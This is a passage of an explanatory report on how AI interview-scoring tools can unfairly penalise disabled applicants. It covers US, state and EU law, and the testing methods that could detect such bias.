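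That case was about national origin, but the same question arises with disability. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) phrases the question as "does it actually measure what the job requires?" She used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination.

### What the Americans with Disabilities Act allows

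The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) protects people with an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity. The U.S. Department of Labor's *ADA 1990* lists hearing, speaking and concentrating among these activities. Two of the Act's rules on employment tests are most relevant to testing for fluency or expressiveness.

Under the screening rule, 42 U.S.C. 12112(b)(6), an employer can use tests that "screen out or tend to screen out" disabled people only if the tests are job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity, according to the text in OpenJurist's *Title 42*. The accuracy rule, 12112(b)(7), requires employers to choose and give tests so that the results reflect the skill or aptitude a test "purports to measure", and not an applicant's impaired sensory, manual or speaking skills. The official text on GovInfo, the US government's publications site,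 makes one exception, for tests that purport to measure those skills. The accuracy rule, which became law in 1990, is close to the psychologists' idea of construct-irrelevant variance.

Suppose software gives an applicant who stutters a low score for "problem solving" because of long pauses. That probably breaks the accuracy rule, because the score reflects impaired speech rather than the skill the test claims to measure. If the vendor renames the score "spoken fluency", the exception may apply. But the employer then has to show under the screening rule that the job needs spoken fluency, which is harder than showing that it needs problem solving.

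The accuracy rule mentions only sensory, manual and speaking skills. It plausibly covers a deaf accent, a blind applicant's gaze or a tremor that slows someone in a timed game. Applicants with autism, depression or a paralysed face would rely mainly on the screening rule, because the accuracy rule doesn't obviously cover them.

In its 1992 manual on the ADA, the EEOC took the view that an applicant can use the screening rule without statistics comparing disabled and non-disabled applicants as groups. This avoids the small-sample problem that defeats most bias audits. The applicant must still show that the disability lowered their score, and the employer or vendor usually holds the records that would show this.

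To defend a test that screens out a disabled applicant, the employer must show both that the test is job-related and that no reasonable accommodation would have let that person do what the job requires.

### Three jobs

The screening rule applies to how an employer uses a test for a particular position, so using the same fluency score could be lawful for one job and unlawful for another.

An employer hiring telephone agents has the best case for a speech test, because callers must understand what the agent tells them. The employer could play each applicant's explanation of a refund to several listeners over a phone line and check whether the listeners know what to do next. Some applicants with severe dysarthria would fail, and the employer might be entitled to reject them if no accommodation would help. Many people who stutter would pass, but an employer that scored pauses or words per minute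 would reject some of them and would have to explain why a slower call is worse. Speed might well matter on an emergency line, but it probably doesn't for refunds.

Testing for expressiveness is harder to justify, even for this job. By HireVue's own figures, non-verbal data added little to its models' predictions, even for jobs with a lot of customer contact. An employer would struggle to defend such a weak signal as a business necessity, especially if it could assess warmth from how an applicant deals with an upset caller.

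A tax adviser who works by text chat, as D.K. did for a time at Intuit, needs to give correct advice in clear writing. A sample chat would test that, unlike a score based on voice. The ADA protects people who can perform a job's essential functions, so if an employer defends the voice score by saying that advisers occasionally phone customers, it matters how often they make these calls and whether a colleague could take them.

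The software engineer is a less clear case than the tax adviser. Engineers have to explain designs and ask questions, and an engineer nobody can understand will delay a team, so it is reasonable to assess "communication". An employer could give applicants a faulty program, ask them to explain the fault in speech or in writing, and see whether another engineer could fix it from the explanation. A spoken explanation with several blocks and many pauses could get full marks. If the employer requires speech because the team holds daily meetings, it should be able to explain why a written update wouldn't be enough.

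### Do customers' and managers' preferences count?

Customers may prefer a fluent agent, but courts have mostly refused to treat such preferences as job requirements. In 1971 a federal appeals court rejected Pan American World Airways' argument that it could hire only women as flight attendants because passengers preferred them. The court held that customers' preferences could count only if the airline would otherwise be unable to provide its primary service, transporting passengers safely. That was a sex discrimination case, but the EEOC applied a similar rule to disability in its 2002 guidance on accommodation, under which an employer can't claim undue hardship because of customers' fears or prejudices.

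Customers' preferences can be mistaken for a measure of performance. Suppose an agent who stutters solves 90% of callers' problems, the same as the rest of the team, but has an average customer rating of 4.1 out of 5 when the team's is 4.5. The gap is evidence about job performance if callers gave lower ratings because they couldn't follow the agent's instructions, but it mostly reflects callers' preferences if they understood the instructions and found the call uncomfortable. An employer that validates its interview software against customer ratings could build that discomfort into its hiring and then defend the software as job-related. Checking whether callers had to ring back would help to separate the two explanations.

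Managers' views carry more legal weight. Under the ADA, courts must consider the employer's judgement about which functions are essential, and must treat a written job description as evidence if the employer prepared it before advertising the job. Employers therefore have considerable freedom to decide what a job involves, but a manager's preference for lively people doesn't make liveliness an essential function. A court is unlikely to accept that night-time data entry requires "high energy" just because the job description demands it.

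### When a test becomes a medical examination

A separate part of the ADA bars employers from giving applicants a medical examination, or asking whether they are disabled, before making a job offer. After an offer, an employer can require an examination if everyone entering the same kind of job has one. The pre-offer ban is stricter than the screening rule because the employer can't defend the examination as job-related. Several appeals courts have also let people sue under the ban without proving that they are disabled.

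The leading case on personality tests is *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005). Rent-A-Center required employees who wanted promotion to take tests that included 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), which clinicians use to help diagnose mental illness. The company argued that it was measuring personality traits and scored the answers for vocational, not clinical, purposes. The federal appeals court in Chicago held that the MMPI was a medical examination because it was designed at least partly to reveal mental illness and using it would hurt the job prospects of people with mental disabilities.

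*Karraker* gives the ACLU's complaints against Aon and Criteria only limited support. The MMPI is a clinical instrument, whereas ADEPT-15 and Emotify are workplace tests that resemble clinical ones. Many ordinary personality questions are also legal under this rule. In its May 2022 guidance on AI and the ADA, the EEOC considered a test with questions about optimism. It did not treat the questions in themselves as a medical inquiry, but warned that the test could unlawfully screen out someone with major depression who answers them negatively. For most trait scores, the screening rule therefore looks like the stronger legal argument.

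Speech software could still violate the ban on medical examinations. Researchers have adapted audio models to rate dysarthric speech. An employer that scored applicants with one of these models would be using a tool designed to assess a medical condition, even if it called the score "vocal clarity". No court appears to have considered such a case.

### The duty to accommodate

Employers must make reasonable accommodations for an applicant's known limitations unless that would cause undue hardship, meaning significant difficulty or expense. In an automated interview, the accommodation might be human captioning, written answers or a conversation with a recruiter who focuses on the content of the applicant's answers.

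The accommodation has to address the cause of the low score. Extra time may help an applicant who needs longer to finish an answer, but not if the model deducts points for pauses. Removing speech features from the score would help, as long as the remaining score isn't based on a faulty transcript. If the software can't transcribe an applicant's speech, a different assessment is probably the only useful accommodation.

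Applicants usually have to disclose a disability to get an accommodation, because employers only have to accommodate "known" limitations. But an employer can break the screening rule even if nobody requests an accommodation. Offering accommodations is necessary, but it doesn't excuse a test that measures something the job doesn't need.

### Federal enforcement in late 2026

These rules are still law, but the federal government does less to enforce them against hiring software than it did in 2024. The EEOC has removed its May 2022 guidance from its website, according to *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), an annual review by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw. The guidance gave the example of software that judges problem-solving from speech patterns, which is unlikely to score an applicant with a speech impediment fairly. It also warned that vendors who call a tool "bias-free" may have checked only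 for bias based on race, sex and similar characteristics. Removing the guidance didn't change the ADA, but employers lost a clear official account of how the Act applies to software.

The larger change concerns disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, whatever the employer intended. In 2025, the president ordered federal agencies to stop relying on it. On 15 September 2025, the EEOC gave its field offices until the end of the month to close charges based solely on disparate impact. Staff were to send the workers "right to sue" letters by 31 October, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). A worker then has 90 days to sue the employer without the agency's help.

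It isn't clear how far this affects disability charges. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Cross v. U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* describes the memo as covering charges under Title VII (race, sex and similar characteristics) and the age discrimination law. Bloomberg Law and Seyfarth Shaw describe it more broadly. A charge under the ADA's screening rule might count as disparate impact, but a charge about a refused accommodation or an unlawful medical examination shouldn't, because neither depends on that theory. The EEOC may therefore be less likely to close a disabled applicant's charge if it includes either of those claims.

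A worker challenged the policy in *Cross v. EEOC*. In November 2025 a federal judge dismissed the case for lack of standing, noting that the worker could still sue her employer directly. Suing is expensive for someone rejected by software because, as Seyfarth Shaw points out, private claimants have to pay for the investigation and data analysis themselves.

The EEOC still brings disability cases. It filed 34 ADA lawsuits in fiscal year 2025, with a focus on workers with impaired hearing or vision, according to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw. One was for an employee who became blind and whose employer didn't let her use a screen reader. Littler (2026), another law firm, counts about 97 EEOC lawsuits on substantive issues in fiscal 2026, similar to the year before, so disability cases made up roughly a third of the 2025 total. The disability cases seem to involve individual employers' decisions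 more than scoring software.

The agency also wants to withdraw its guidelines on hiring tests and has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The guidelines date from 1978 and are the source of the 0.8 rule of thumb for selection rates. Withdrawing them would matter less for disability than for race or sex, because they never covered disability discrimination.

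### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley filed *Mobley v. Workday*, a closely watched US lawsuit over hiring software, in a federal court in California in 2023. Workday sells software that employers use to receive and screen applications. Mobley and three other applicants allege that its tools discriminated against them, variously because of their race, age, sex or disability.

This court has already accepted that a vendor could be liable as the employers' agent. Workday argued that it wasn't the applicants' employer. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the judge agreed it wasn't an employment agency either, but found it plausible that employers had delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. By the same reasoning, a company that scores video interviews might be liable if its scores decide who goes forward.

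Two rulings in 2026 dealt with a disability claim by Jill Hughes, who has had cancer and has asthma. In March, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim but let Hughes amend it, and allowed the age claims to continue, HR Dive reported. Hughes then alleged that Workday's tools can detect signs of illness, such as medical leave or patterns of treatment and recovery, and reject people because of them. On 22 June, Lin let the amended claim proceed.

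The June ruling was narrow. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Workday had objected that the new theory went beyond the changes the court had permitted, and the judge disagreed. HR Dive adds that she thought the new details strengthened the claim. Nobody has yet proved that the software did any of this. The claim is about career history rather than voices or faces, but it involves the same kind of substitution, in which a gap in employment caused by illness is treated as a sign of a weaker candidate.

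In July the judge refused Workday's request for an immediate appeal on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* A final decision on whether the tools discriminate probably won't come soon.

### California and Colorado

Under California rules that took effect on 1 October 2025, a system that analyses an applicant's tone of voice or facial expressions may discriminate on grounds including disability, race and national origin, according to Mondaq's *California Adopts New Employment AI Regulations Effective October 1, 2025*. An employer can still use such a system but may have to offer an accommodation.

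The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) goes further than the ADA in several ways. Its accuracy rule requires a test to reflect the applicant's skills rather than their "disability", and isn't limited to impaired sensory, manual and speaking skills, so it should cover autism and facial paralysis. An employer defending a test that screens out disabled people must show that no less discriminatory test would serve its goals equally well. Applicants also don't need statistical comparisons to show that a test screened them out.

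The same text affects vendors' claims about fairness. In a discrimination case, the presence or absence of anti-bias testing is relevant, as is how recent and broad the testing was. An audit limited to race and sex, like those under New York City's Local Law 144, would be little help to an employer accused of disability discrimination. Employers must also keep data from automated systems for four years, which could help an applicant find out what lowered a score.

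California's definition of a medical examination may be the most important difference for the complaint against Criteria. The California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) states that tests, questions or puzzle games that elicit information about a disability may be unlawful medical inquiries. In *Karraker*, it mattered that the MMPI was designed to reveal illness, but a claimant in California may need to show only that a test is likely to reveal a disability.

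Colorado has moved the other way, repealing and replacing its 2024 AI Act on 14 May 2026, before the Act took effect. It would have required companies to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The new law drops that duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

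The remaining protections are mostly rights to information and review, set out in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. If an employer rejects an applicant with a deaf accent after an interview scored by software, it must have given notice that it was using the software. Within 30 days of the decision, it must also explain in plain language what part the software played. The applicant can then ask for a human review, which the employer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the available relevant primary evidence, and can't simply default to the software's output.

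The review could help this applicant a lot if the primary evidence includes the recording, because a reviewer who listens may understand words that the software transcribed incorrectly. The right to correct personal data is less useful because it covers factual errors, which might include a faulty transcript, but not opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant who stutters but whose transcript is accurate would have nothing to correct, even if the fluency score was irrelevant to the job.

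Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these rights, but applicants can still sue under the state's existing anti-discrimination law. The new act holds the vendor and the employer each responsible for their share of the fault, and it voids contract terms that would make one pay for the other's discrimination. It also requires vendors to disclose known limitations, so a vendor that knows its software works badly for deaf speakers must tell employers.

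### The European Union's ban on inferring emotions

The European Union has the strictest rules on enthusiasm scores. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's introductory text lists excitement, satisfaction and amusement as examples of emotions. A tool that rates enthusiasm from a face or tone of voice is therefore very likely illegal.

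The article refers to the "workplace" and doesn't mention job applicants. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret the word broadly to include candidates during recruitment. The guidelines don't bind courts, but this interpretation makes sense because an applicant is no better able to refuse than an employee.

The same guidelines limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, such as facial movements, voice or typing rhythm. The ban doesn't cover software that infers emotion only from the words of a text. It should therefore apply if a recruiter uploads a recording and asks a model to rate the applicant's enthusiasm from their voice, but probably not if the recruiter pastes in the transcript instead, even though the transcript may carry traces of a stutter or an accent.

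Employers also can't rely much on the exceptions for "medical or safety reasons", which are narrow under the guidelines. A system that monitors staff for stress or burnout doesn't qualify just because the employer calls it a health measure. A system that detects fatigue in pilots isn't banned, because pain and fatigue don't count as emotions under the Act.

Competence isn't an emotion either, and "communication" may not be. The ban also allows a tool to detect a smile, as long as nobody uses the smile to infer a feeling. A vendor could therefore try to avoid the ban by scoring smiles under "communication" instead of "enthusiasm". Regulators might still treat this as inferring an emotion, but the boundary is untested.

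Tools that the ban doesn't cover will still face the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include software for evaluating job candidates. The makers of these systems will have to manage risks, examine their training data for bias and design for human oversight. The EU had planned to apply these rules from August 2026, but a regulation published on 24 July 2026 changed the timetable (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the new date for stand-alone systems as 2 December 2027, and PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists employment among the uses covered by that date. The ban on inferring emotions remains in force.

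Until then, a disabled applicant in the EU who gets a low score from a text-only tool has to rely mainly on older law. A directive from 2000 prohibits employment practices that put disabled people at a particular disadvantage without a good reason, and requires employers to provide reasonable accommodation.

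## What would detect or prevent the failure?

An employer can test directly whether its software penalises a stutter, without waiting for disabled applicants to come forward. Several other safeguards exist, but most address only one kind of error, and researchers have tried few of them on disabled applicants.

### Scoring the same answer twice

A paired test compares two versions of an answer that have the same content but different delivery. Suppose a vendor wants to check a tool that scores transcripts. A person who stutters records an answer, and an audio editor cuts out the blocks and repetitions to make a fluent version in the same voice. Speech recognition software transcribes both recordings. A person then transcribes each one twice, first with every repetition and then with only the intended words. The tool might give these (invented) scores out of 5:

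| Recording | Software transcript | Human transcript, repetitions kept | Human transcript, intended words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Stuttered | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.7 |

The stuttered version scores 0.7 points lower with the software's transcripts. An accurate transcript narrows the gap to 0.4, and removing the repetitions as well closes it. Better speech recognition would therefore close less than half of the gap. If the tool also analyses the voice, the tester can supply the same transcript with both recordings, and any remaining gap must come from the sound.

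The tester should also delete an important step from the answer and check that the score falls. Otherwise a tool that gives everyone an average mark would pass.

*Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) reports paired tests of a system that uses GPT-5 models to score students' written answers about skills such as teamwork. The researchers, who both work for the testing company Acuity Insights, altered 545 answers and scored them again. Random errors in up to 30% of the characters made little difference, but at 40% the average score fell from 3.11 to 2.24 out of 5. This is reassuring for applicants with dyslexia, whose spelling errors are usually much milder.

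It is weaker evidence about speech, because speech recognition software tends to replace one real word with another. A language model can guess that "custmoer" means "customer", but "the tape" doesn't look like a misspelling of "therapy".

Paired tests need far fewer people than audits of pass rates, because each answer serves as its own comparison. Walsh and Ivan's estimates were precise to within about 0.09 standard deviations. At that precision, about 130 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the smallest deduction in the earlier worked example. An audit would have needed about 11,000 applicants to detect it. The pairs should come from many speakers, since 130 answers from one person would mainly show how the tool treats that person.

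Generating speech is quicker than recording it. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues cloned voices with different accents, then checked that transcription software handled all the accents about equally well and that the voices sounded equally natural. *Learning from Real Stuttering* (2026) describes synthetic stuttered Mandarin made for training speech recognition. Listeners rated its realism and could count a stutter only if they heard it in the audio, even if the transcript marked one. Similar recordings could supply the stuttered half of a paired test. Miller and colleagues found that synthetic and real speech gave very similar results in their tests of audio models, though those tests varied emotion and not fluency.

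Testers should also try combinations of characteristics. In the voice-cloning study, replies to women with Eastern European accents averaged 3.15 out of 5 for helpfulness, the lowest of any group, and replies to men with the same accent averaged 0.38 higher. Each group had only one voice, so the gap may reflect those particular voices. But a vendor that tests stutters and accents separately could miss a larger penalty for people who have both.

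A paired test can also show less than it seems to. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) kept a learner's words the same and changed only how the transcript recorded the pauses. A language model's fluency scores didn't change, but every version contained information about the pauses, so the result doesn't show that pauses have no effect.

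Results for one model may not apply to another. All the models that Kharchenko and colleagues tested penalised hedging, but about half showed no significant bias against signs of an accent in written answers. Vendors would therefore have to repeat the tests whenever they change models.

Paired tests are the best way to find errors in recording or interpreting a signal. They can't show that a trait is badly defined. They also miss the effect of a stutter on what people choose to say, such as when someone gives a short answer to avoid blocking.

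### Testing whether questions work the same way for everyone

Personality questionnaires need a different check because they have no delivery to vary. Psychologists usually test measurement invariance in stages:

- Do the same statements group together into the same traits for autistic and non-autistic people?
- Is each statement equally closely related to its trait in both groups?
- Do people with the same level of the trait give the same answers on average?

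Comparing the groups' average scores makes sense only if a questionnaire passes all three.

Invariance tests can find a flawed questionnaire and help researchers repair one. *A Measurement Invariance Analysis of the Interpersonal Needs Questionnaire* applied these tests to two questionnaires used in research on suicide risk, with 342 autistic and 353 non-autistic people. One failed at the first stage, so its scores don't mean the same thing in both groups. The other passed all three stages after the researchers modified it.

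Researchers can also examine single statements. *Is the Autism-Spectrum Quotient a Valid Measure of Traits* compared autistic and non-autistic adults with the same overall level of autistic traits. Five of the 50 statements worked differently in the two groups. Non-autistic adults were more likely to agree with "I enjoy social occasions", by 0.79 log-odds, which for a yes-or-no question would raise a 50% chance of agreeing to about 69%. A hiring test that used this statement to measure liveliness could give different scores to people who are equally lively.

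The problem can affect most of a questionnaire. *Measurement invariance of the parent-reported Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire in autistic adolescents* found such differences in 18 of 25 items for 17-year-olds, including one about being considerate of other people's feelings. Parents filled in that questionnaire, so the result is only indirect evidence about job applicants. Whelpley and colleagues suggest that similar problems can be expected in hiring because many personality items ask people to interpret social norms or infer how others see them.

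A serious limitation of these tests is that they can't detect a bias that affects every question equally. Suppose an interview has five questions and a stutter lowers the score on each by the same amount. The questions still relate to one another in the usual way, and people with the same total still have similar scores on each question, whether or not they stutter. The statistics would look the same if people who stutter were less competent. An investigator needs evidence from outside the interview to tell the difference.

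### Recruiting disabled testers

A vendor can get that evidence by paying disabled people to take the assessment. The vendor then doesn't have to rely on applicants to disclose a disability, and can recruit people with the conditions most likely to affect the score. With 60 people who stutter and 60 who don't, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of half a standard deviation. Detecting smaller gaps would require more people or a paired test using the panel's recordings.

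A gap between the groups could reflect a difference in skill rather than a fault in the tool, so each tester should also do a sample of the work, marked by someone who doesn't see or hear them. For a software job, testers could repair a program and the marker could check whether it runs. If people who stutter repair programs as well as others but get lower interview scores for problem solving, those scores are probably wrong. The work sample must not depend on the same signal as the interview score, so a phone call scored from a software transcript would be a poor choice.

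Later job performance is a weaker check because the employer sees it only for people it hired.

HireVue tells customers that autistic candidates scored the same as graduate applicants on its games. That claim goes a little further than the study by Willis and colleagues described earlier. Other vendors should still run similar studies. A panel's results apply only to the assessment and conditions it tested, and volunteers with nothing at stake may behave differently from nervous applicants.

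### Removing signals and correcting transcripts

The simplest way to stop a tool misreading a face or voice is not to score either. This may make the tool agree less closely with human raters. *E-AVI* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores interviews from words, sound and video, trained on some of the 2,011 recorded answers in a public collection. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.541 with the human ratings. The correlation fell to 0.490 without video, 0.458 without audio and 0.439 without text, so removing the voice reduced agreement nearly as much as removing the words.

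That loss doesn't necessarily make the assessments less accurate. If the raters were reacting to voices, a model that can't hear them will reproduce fewer of those reactions, including any prejudice against unusual speech. The system's claims about voices and faces were also less reliable than its claims about words. Two people checked 870 of its observations against the recordings and found full support for 89.5% of those about the text, 77.4% about the video and 74.8% about the audio.

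Removing these signals does nothing for an applicant whose words the software can't transcribe.

 

A person can correct the transcript for that applicant. Some hospitals already have staff check the notes that AI software makes of medical appointments, according to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025). Correcting every transcript would be expensive and probably change little for most people, since Hickman and colleagues found no meaningful bias in scores from ordinary transcription errors. Correction would matter most for people with severe dysarthria or a strong deaf accent.

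A cheaper option is to show all applicants their transcripts and let them fix mistakes. They know what they meant to say, and nobody has to disclose a disability. Some might also improve their answers, so the employer would need to keep the recordings and check a sample of the corrected transcripts against them. Neither method recovers words an applicant never got to say because the software cut them off.

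### Scoring tasks instead of traits

If the trait itself is badly defined, the employer has to change what it measures. It could give applicants for a support job a customer's complaint and check whether their reply would solve the problem, instead of rating how lively they are. The employer would then have to define a good result, which is easier to justify than a preferred personality.

Walsh and Ivan's scoring model was designed to reward behaviour such as resolving a disagreement, and to ignore spelling and writing style. It followed this design fairly well. Padding an answer by restating the scenario had almost no effect on the score, although adding a stock phrase about being respectful raised it slightly.

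A realistic task can still measure disability instead of competence. *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation* notes earlier evidence that spoken responses predict performance better than written or multiple-choice ones, but scoring them by computer requires speech recognition. For a job done mostly in writing, a written task avoids speech recognition and is closer to the work. Time limits need the same scrutiny, because a deadline the job doesn't have could turn a test of problem solving into a test of typing speed.

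### Declining to give a score

A system can also defer judgment when an answer contains too little evidence. Alsayed's procedure checks each answer against three criteria. It advances a candidate only if it can quote supporting evidence for all three, and rejects a candidate only if it can quote evidence of bad practice on at least one criterion. Otherwise it defers the decision, so an unintelligible transcript should lead to a deferral, not a rejection.

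A further check compares three versions of the same answer, such as a conversational one and a concise one. Unless all three lead to the same decision, the procedure defers all of them. Alsayed tested the procedure on 540 synthetic answers, of which 216 made up the final test:

| Method | Answers decided | Decisions that disagreed with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical scores, with middling scores deferred | 71.3% | 3 of 154 |
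| Evidence classed as positive, negative or insufficient | 92.6% | 9 of 200 |
| Evidence classed, quotations checked | 90.3% | 8 of 195 |
| Evidence classed, quotations and consistency checked | 85.2% | 7 of 184 |

The consistency check deferred 11 more answers, but 10 of those decisions had agreed with the reference. It was more useful in an earlier round, when 11 of the 26 decisions it deferred had disagreed with the reference. The simple numerical method had the lowest rate of disagreement but left more answers undecided. Alsayed therefore doesn't claim that the full procedure is better overall.

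The study can't show whether abstention helps disabled people, because its reference judgements came mostly from AI and it included no real applicants and no comparison between groups. The quotation check also can't catch transcription errors, because it looks for the quoted words in the text of the answer. If speech recognition software has turned "I calmed the customer down" into "I came to customer town", the wrong words will pass the check. Real applicants also give only one version of an answer, so a person or another model would have to write the others.

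What happens after the AI declines to score an applicant matters just as much. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 25 applicants finished an interview but got no AI score because their answers were too short. Some people who stutter keep their answers short on purpose. Declining to score them protects them if a recruiter listens to the recording, but they still lose the job if the recruiter only looks at ranked candidates.

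### Why accommodation on request isn't enough

Employers have a legal duty to accommodate disabled applicants, but applicants usually have to ask, and to ask for the right change they have to know what the software scores. Someone with Parkinson's disease won't ask an employer to ignore facial movement if nobody has told them that the software measures it. They may ask for extra time, get it, and receive the same low score.

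Extra time is also the easiest accommodation to automate. HireVue's platform lets candidates request it for most types of interview, but employers can switch this option off and use their own procedure. HireVue recommends that a person decide what each candidate needs, because needs vary so much. Some of its customers let candidates answer in sign language and leave those interviews unscored. That is sensible, but the employer then needs a fair way to compare a signed interview with hundreds of scored ones.

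Asking for a change usually means disclosing a disability, which can count against a candidate. Declining to answer questions about disability isn't a reliable defence either. Two of the language models that Kamruzzaman and Kim tested preferred candidates who declined over those who disclosed, but GPT-4o mini preferred those who disclosed.

Employers can avoid much of this failure by letting every applicant choose, without giving a reason, whether to record a video, record audio, write the answers or talk to a recruiter. They would also tell applicants what they score in each format. Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić make a similar case for designs that account for variation in people's speech from the start.

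The interview format affects who stays in the process. Avery and colleagues randomly assigned real applicants to different formats. Only 40% of those invited to a recorded interview completed it, while 68% of the 94 invited to a live online interview took part. Completion was about 6 percentage points lower for recorded video than for recorded audio. Applicants couldn't choose their format, so the study doesn't show which ones disabled applicants would pick.

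Letting candidates choose between video and writing creates two problems. Written answers may earn higher or lower scores than spoken ones for reasons unrelated to skill, so the employer would have to check that the formats are comparable. And if nearly everyone chooses video, choosing to write may suggest that a candidate has a disability. Recruiters could avoid the second problem by reading all the answers as corrected text, at least for jobs that don't depend on speech.

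### Would human interviewers do better?

Going back to human interviewers would remove errors caused by software, but people react to the same signals. In the studies described earlier, a stutter, an accent or, on video, autism could count against an applicant. Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić cite a 2006 study in which more than 70% of people who stutter thought their speech limited their job prospects.

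*From bias to balance* (Recouvreur, 2026) describes a Macquarie University study of how human resources professionals choose between equally qualified candidates. In complex decisions, 238 professionals chose the disabled candidate 34% of the time, compared with the 50% expected without bias. The gap was much smaller in simple decisions. The researchers then tried generative AI that prompted people to focus on the skills the job needs. This nearly doubled the selection rate of disabled candidates in some cases and raised it above 50% in others.

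The choices were hypothetical, and the article doesn't break down the results by type of disability. The AI advised people and didn't score anyone's voice or face. The study is good evidence that human judgement can be biased against disabled candidates, but it doesn't show that interview software would be fairer.

Avery and colleagues' experiment, led from Monash University, is the most direct comparison of software and recruiters. About 3,300 people applied for real jobs as programmers, web designers or content creators. Four professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool independently scored the same 1,019 interviews. The tool used only transcripts, and its description closely resembles HireVue's account of its own system.

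About a year later, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn. Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have found a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the same difference in recruiters' scores. The AI tool also gave women and underrepresented racial minorities higher scores than the recruiters did.

This is a real but limited advantage for the software. The AI scores explained only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job. Finding a job also depends on other employers, who may share the same prejudices or use the same tool. If they all reject applicants with a deaf accent, a low score will correctly predict that those applicants stay unemployed.

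The recruiters' scores for the first question correlated with their scores for each later question at more than 0.80, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the AI. Avery and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, meaning the first answer shaped the recruiters' view of the rest. The same pattern would appear if recruiters were reacting to something in every answer, such as the applicant's voice, and either effect would disadvantage an applicant who stutters.

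The experiment didn't measure disability, so it can't show whether disabled applicants would do better with the recruiters or the software. It reports results by gender and race, and its summary of the applicants covers work experience, employment and education.

Unlike a recorded interview, a human interviewer can wait through a stuttering block, repeat a question, or ask an applicant who looks away whether they need anything. Different interviewers also make different mistakes, so an applicant misjudged by one employer may do well with the next, whereas a widely used tool can repeat its error at every company that buys it. But an interviewer with only a general impression to go on will probably judge fluency and eye contact, as the tool does. Interviewers are more likely to be fair if they have a job task to discuss, have clear criteria for the content of the answer, and don't have to score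 enthusiasm.
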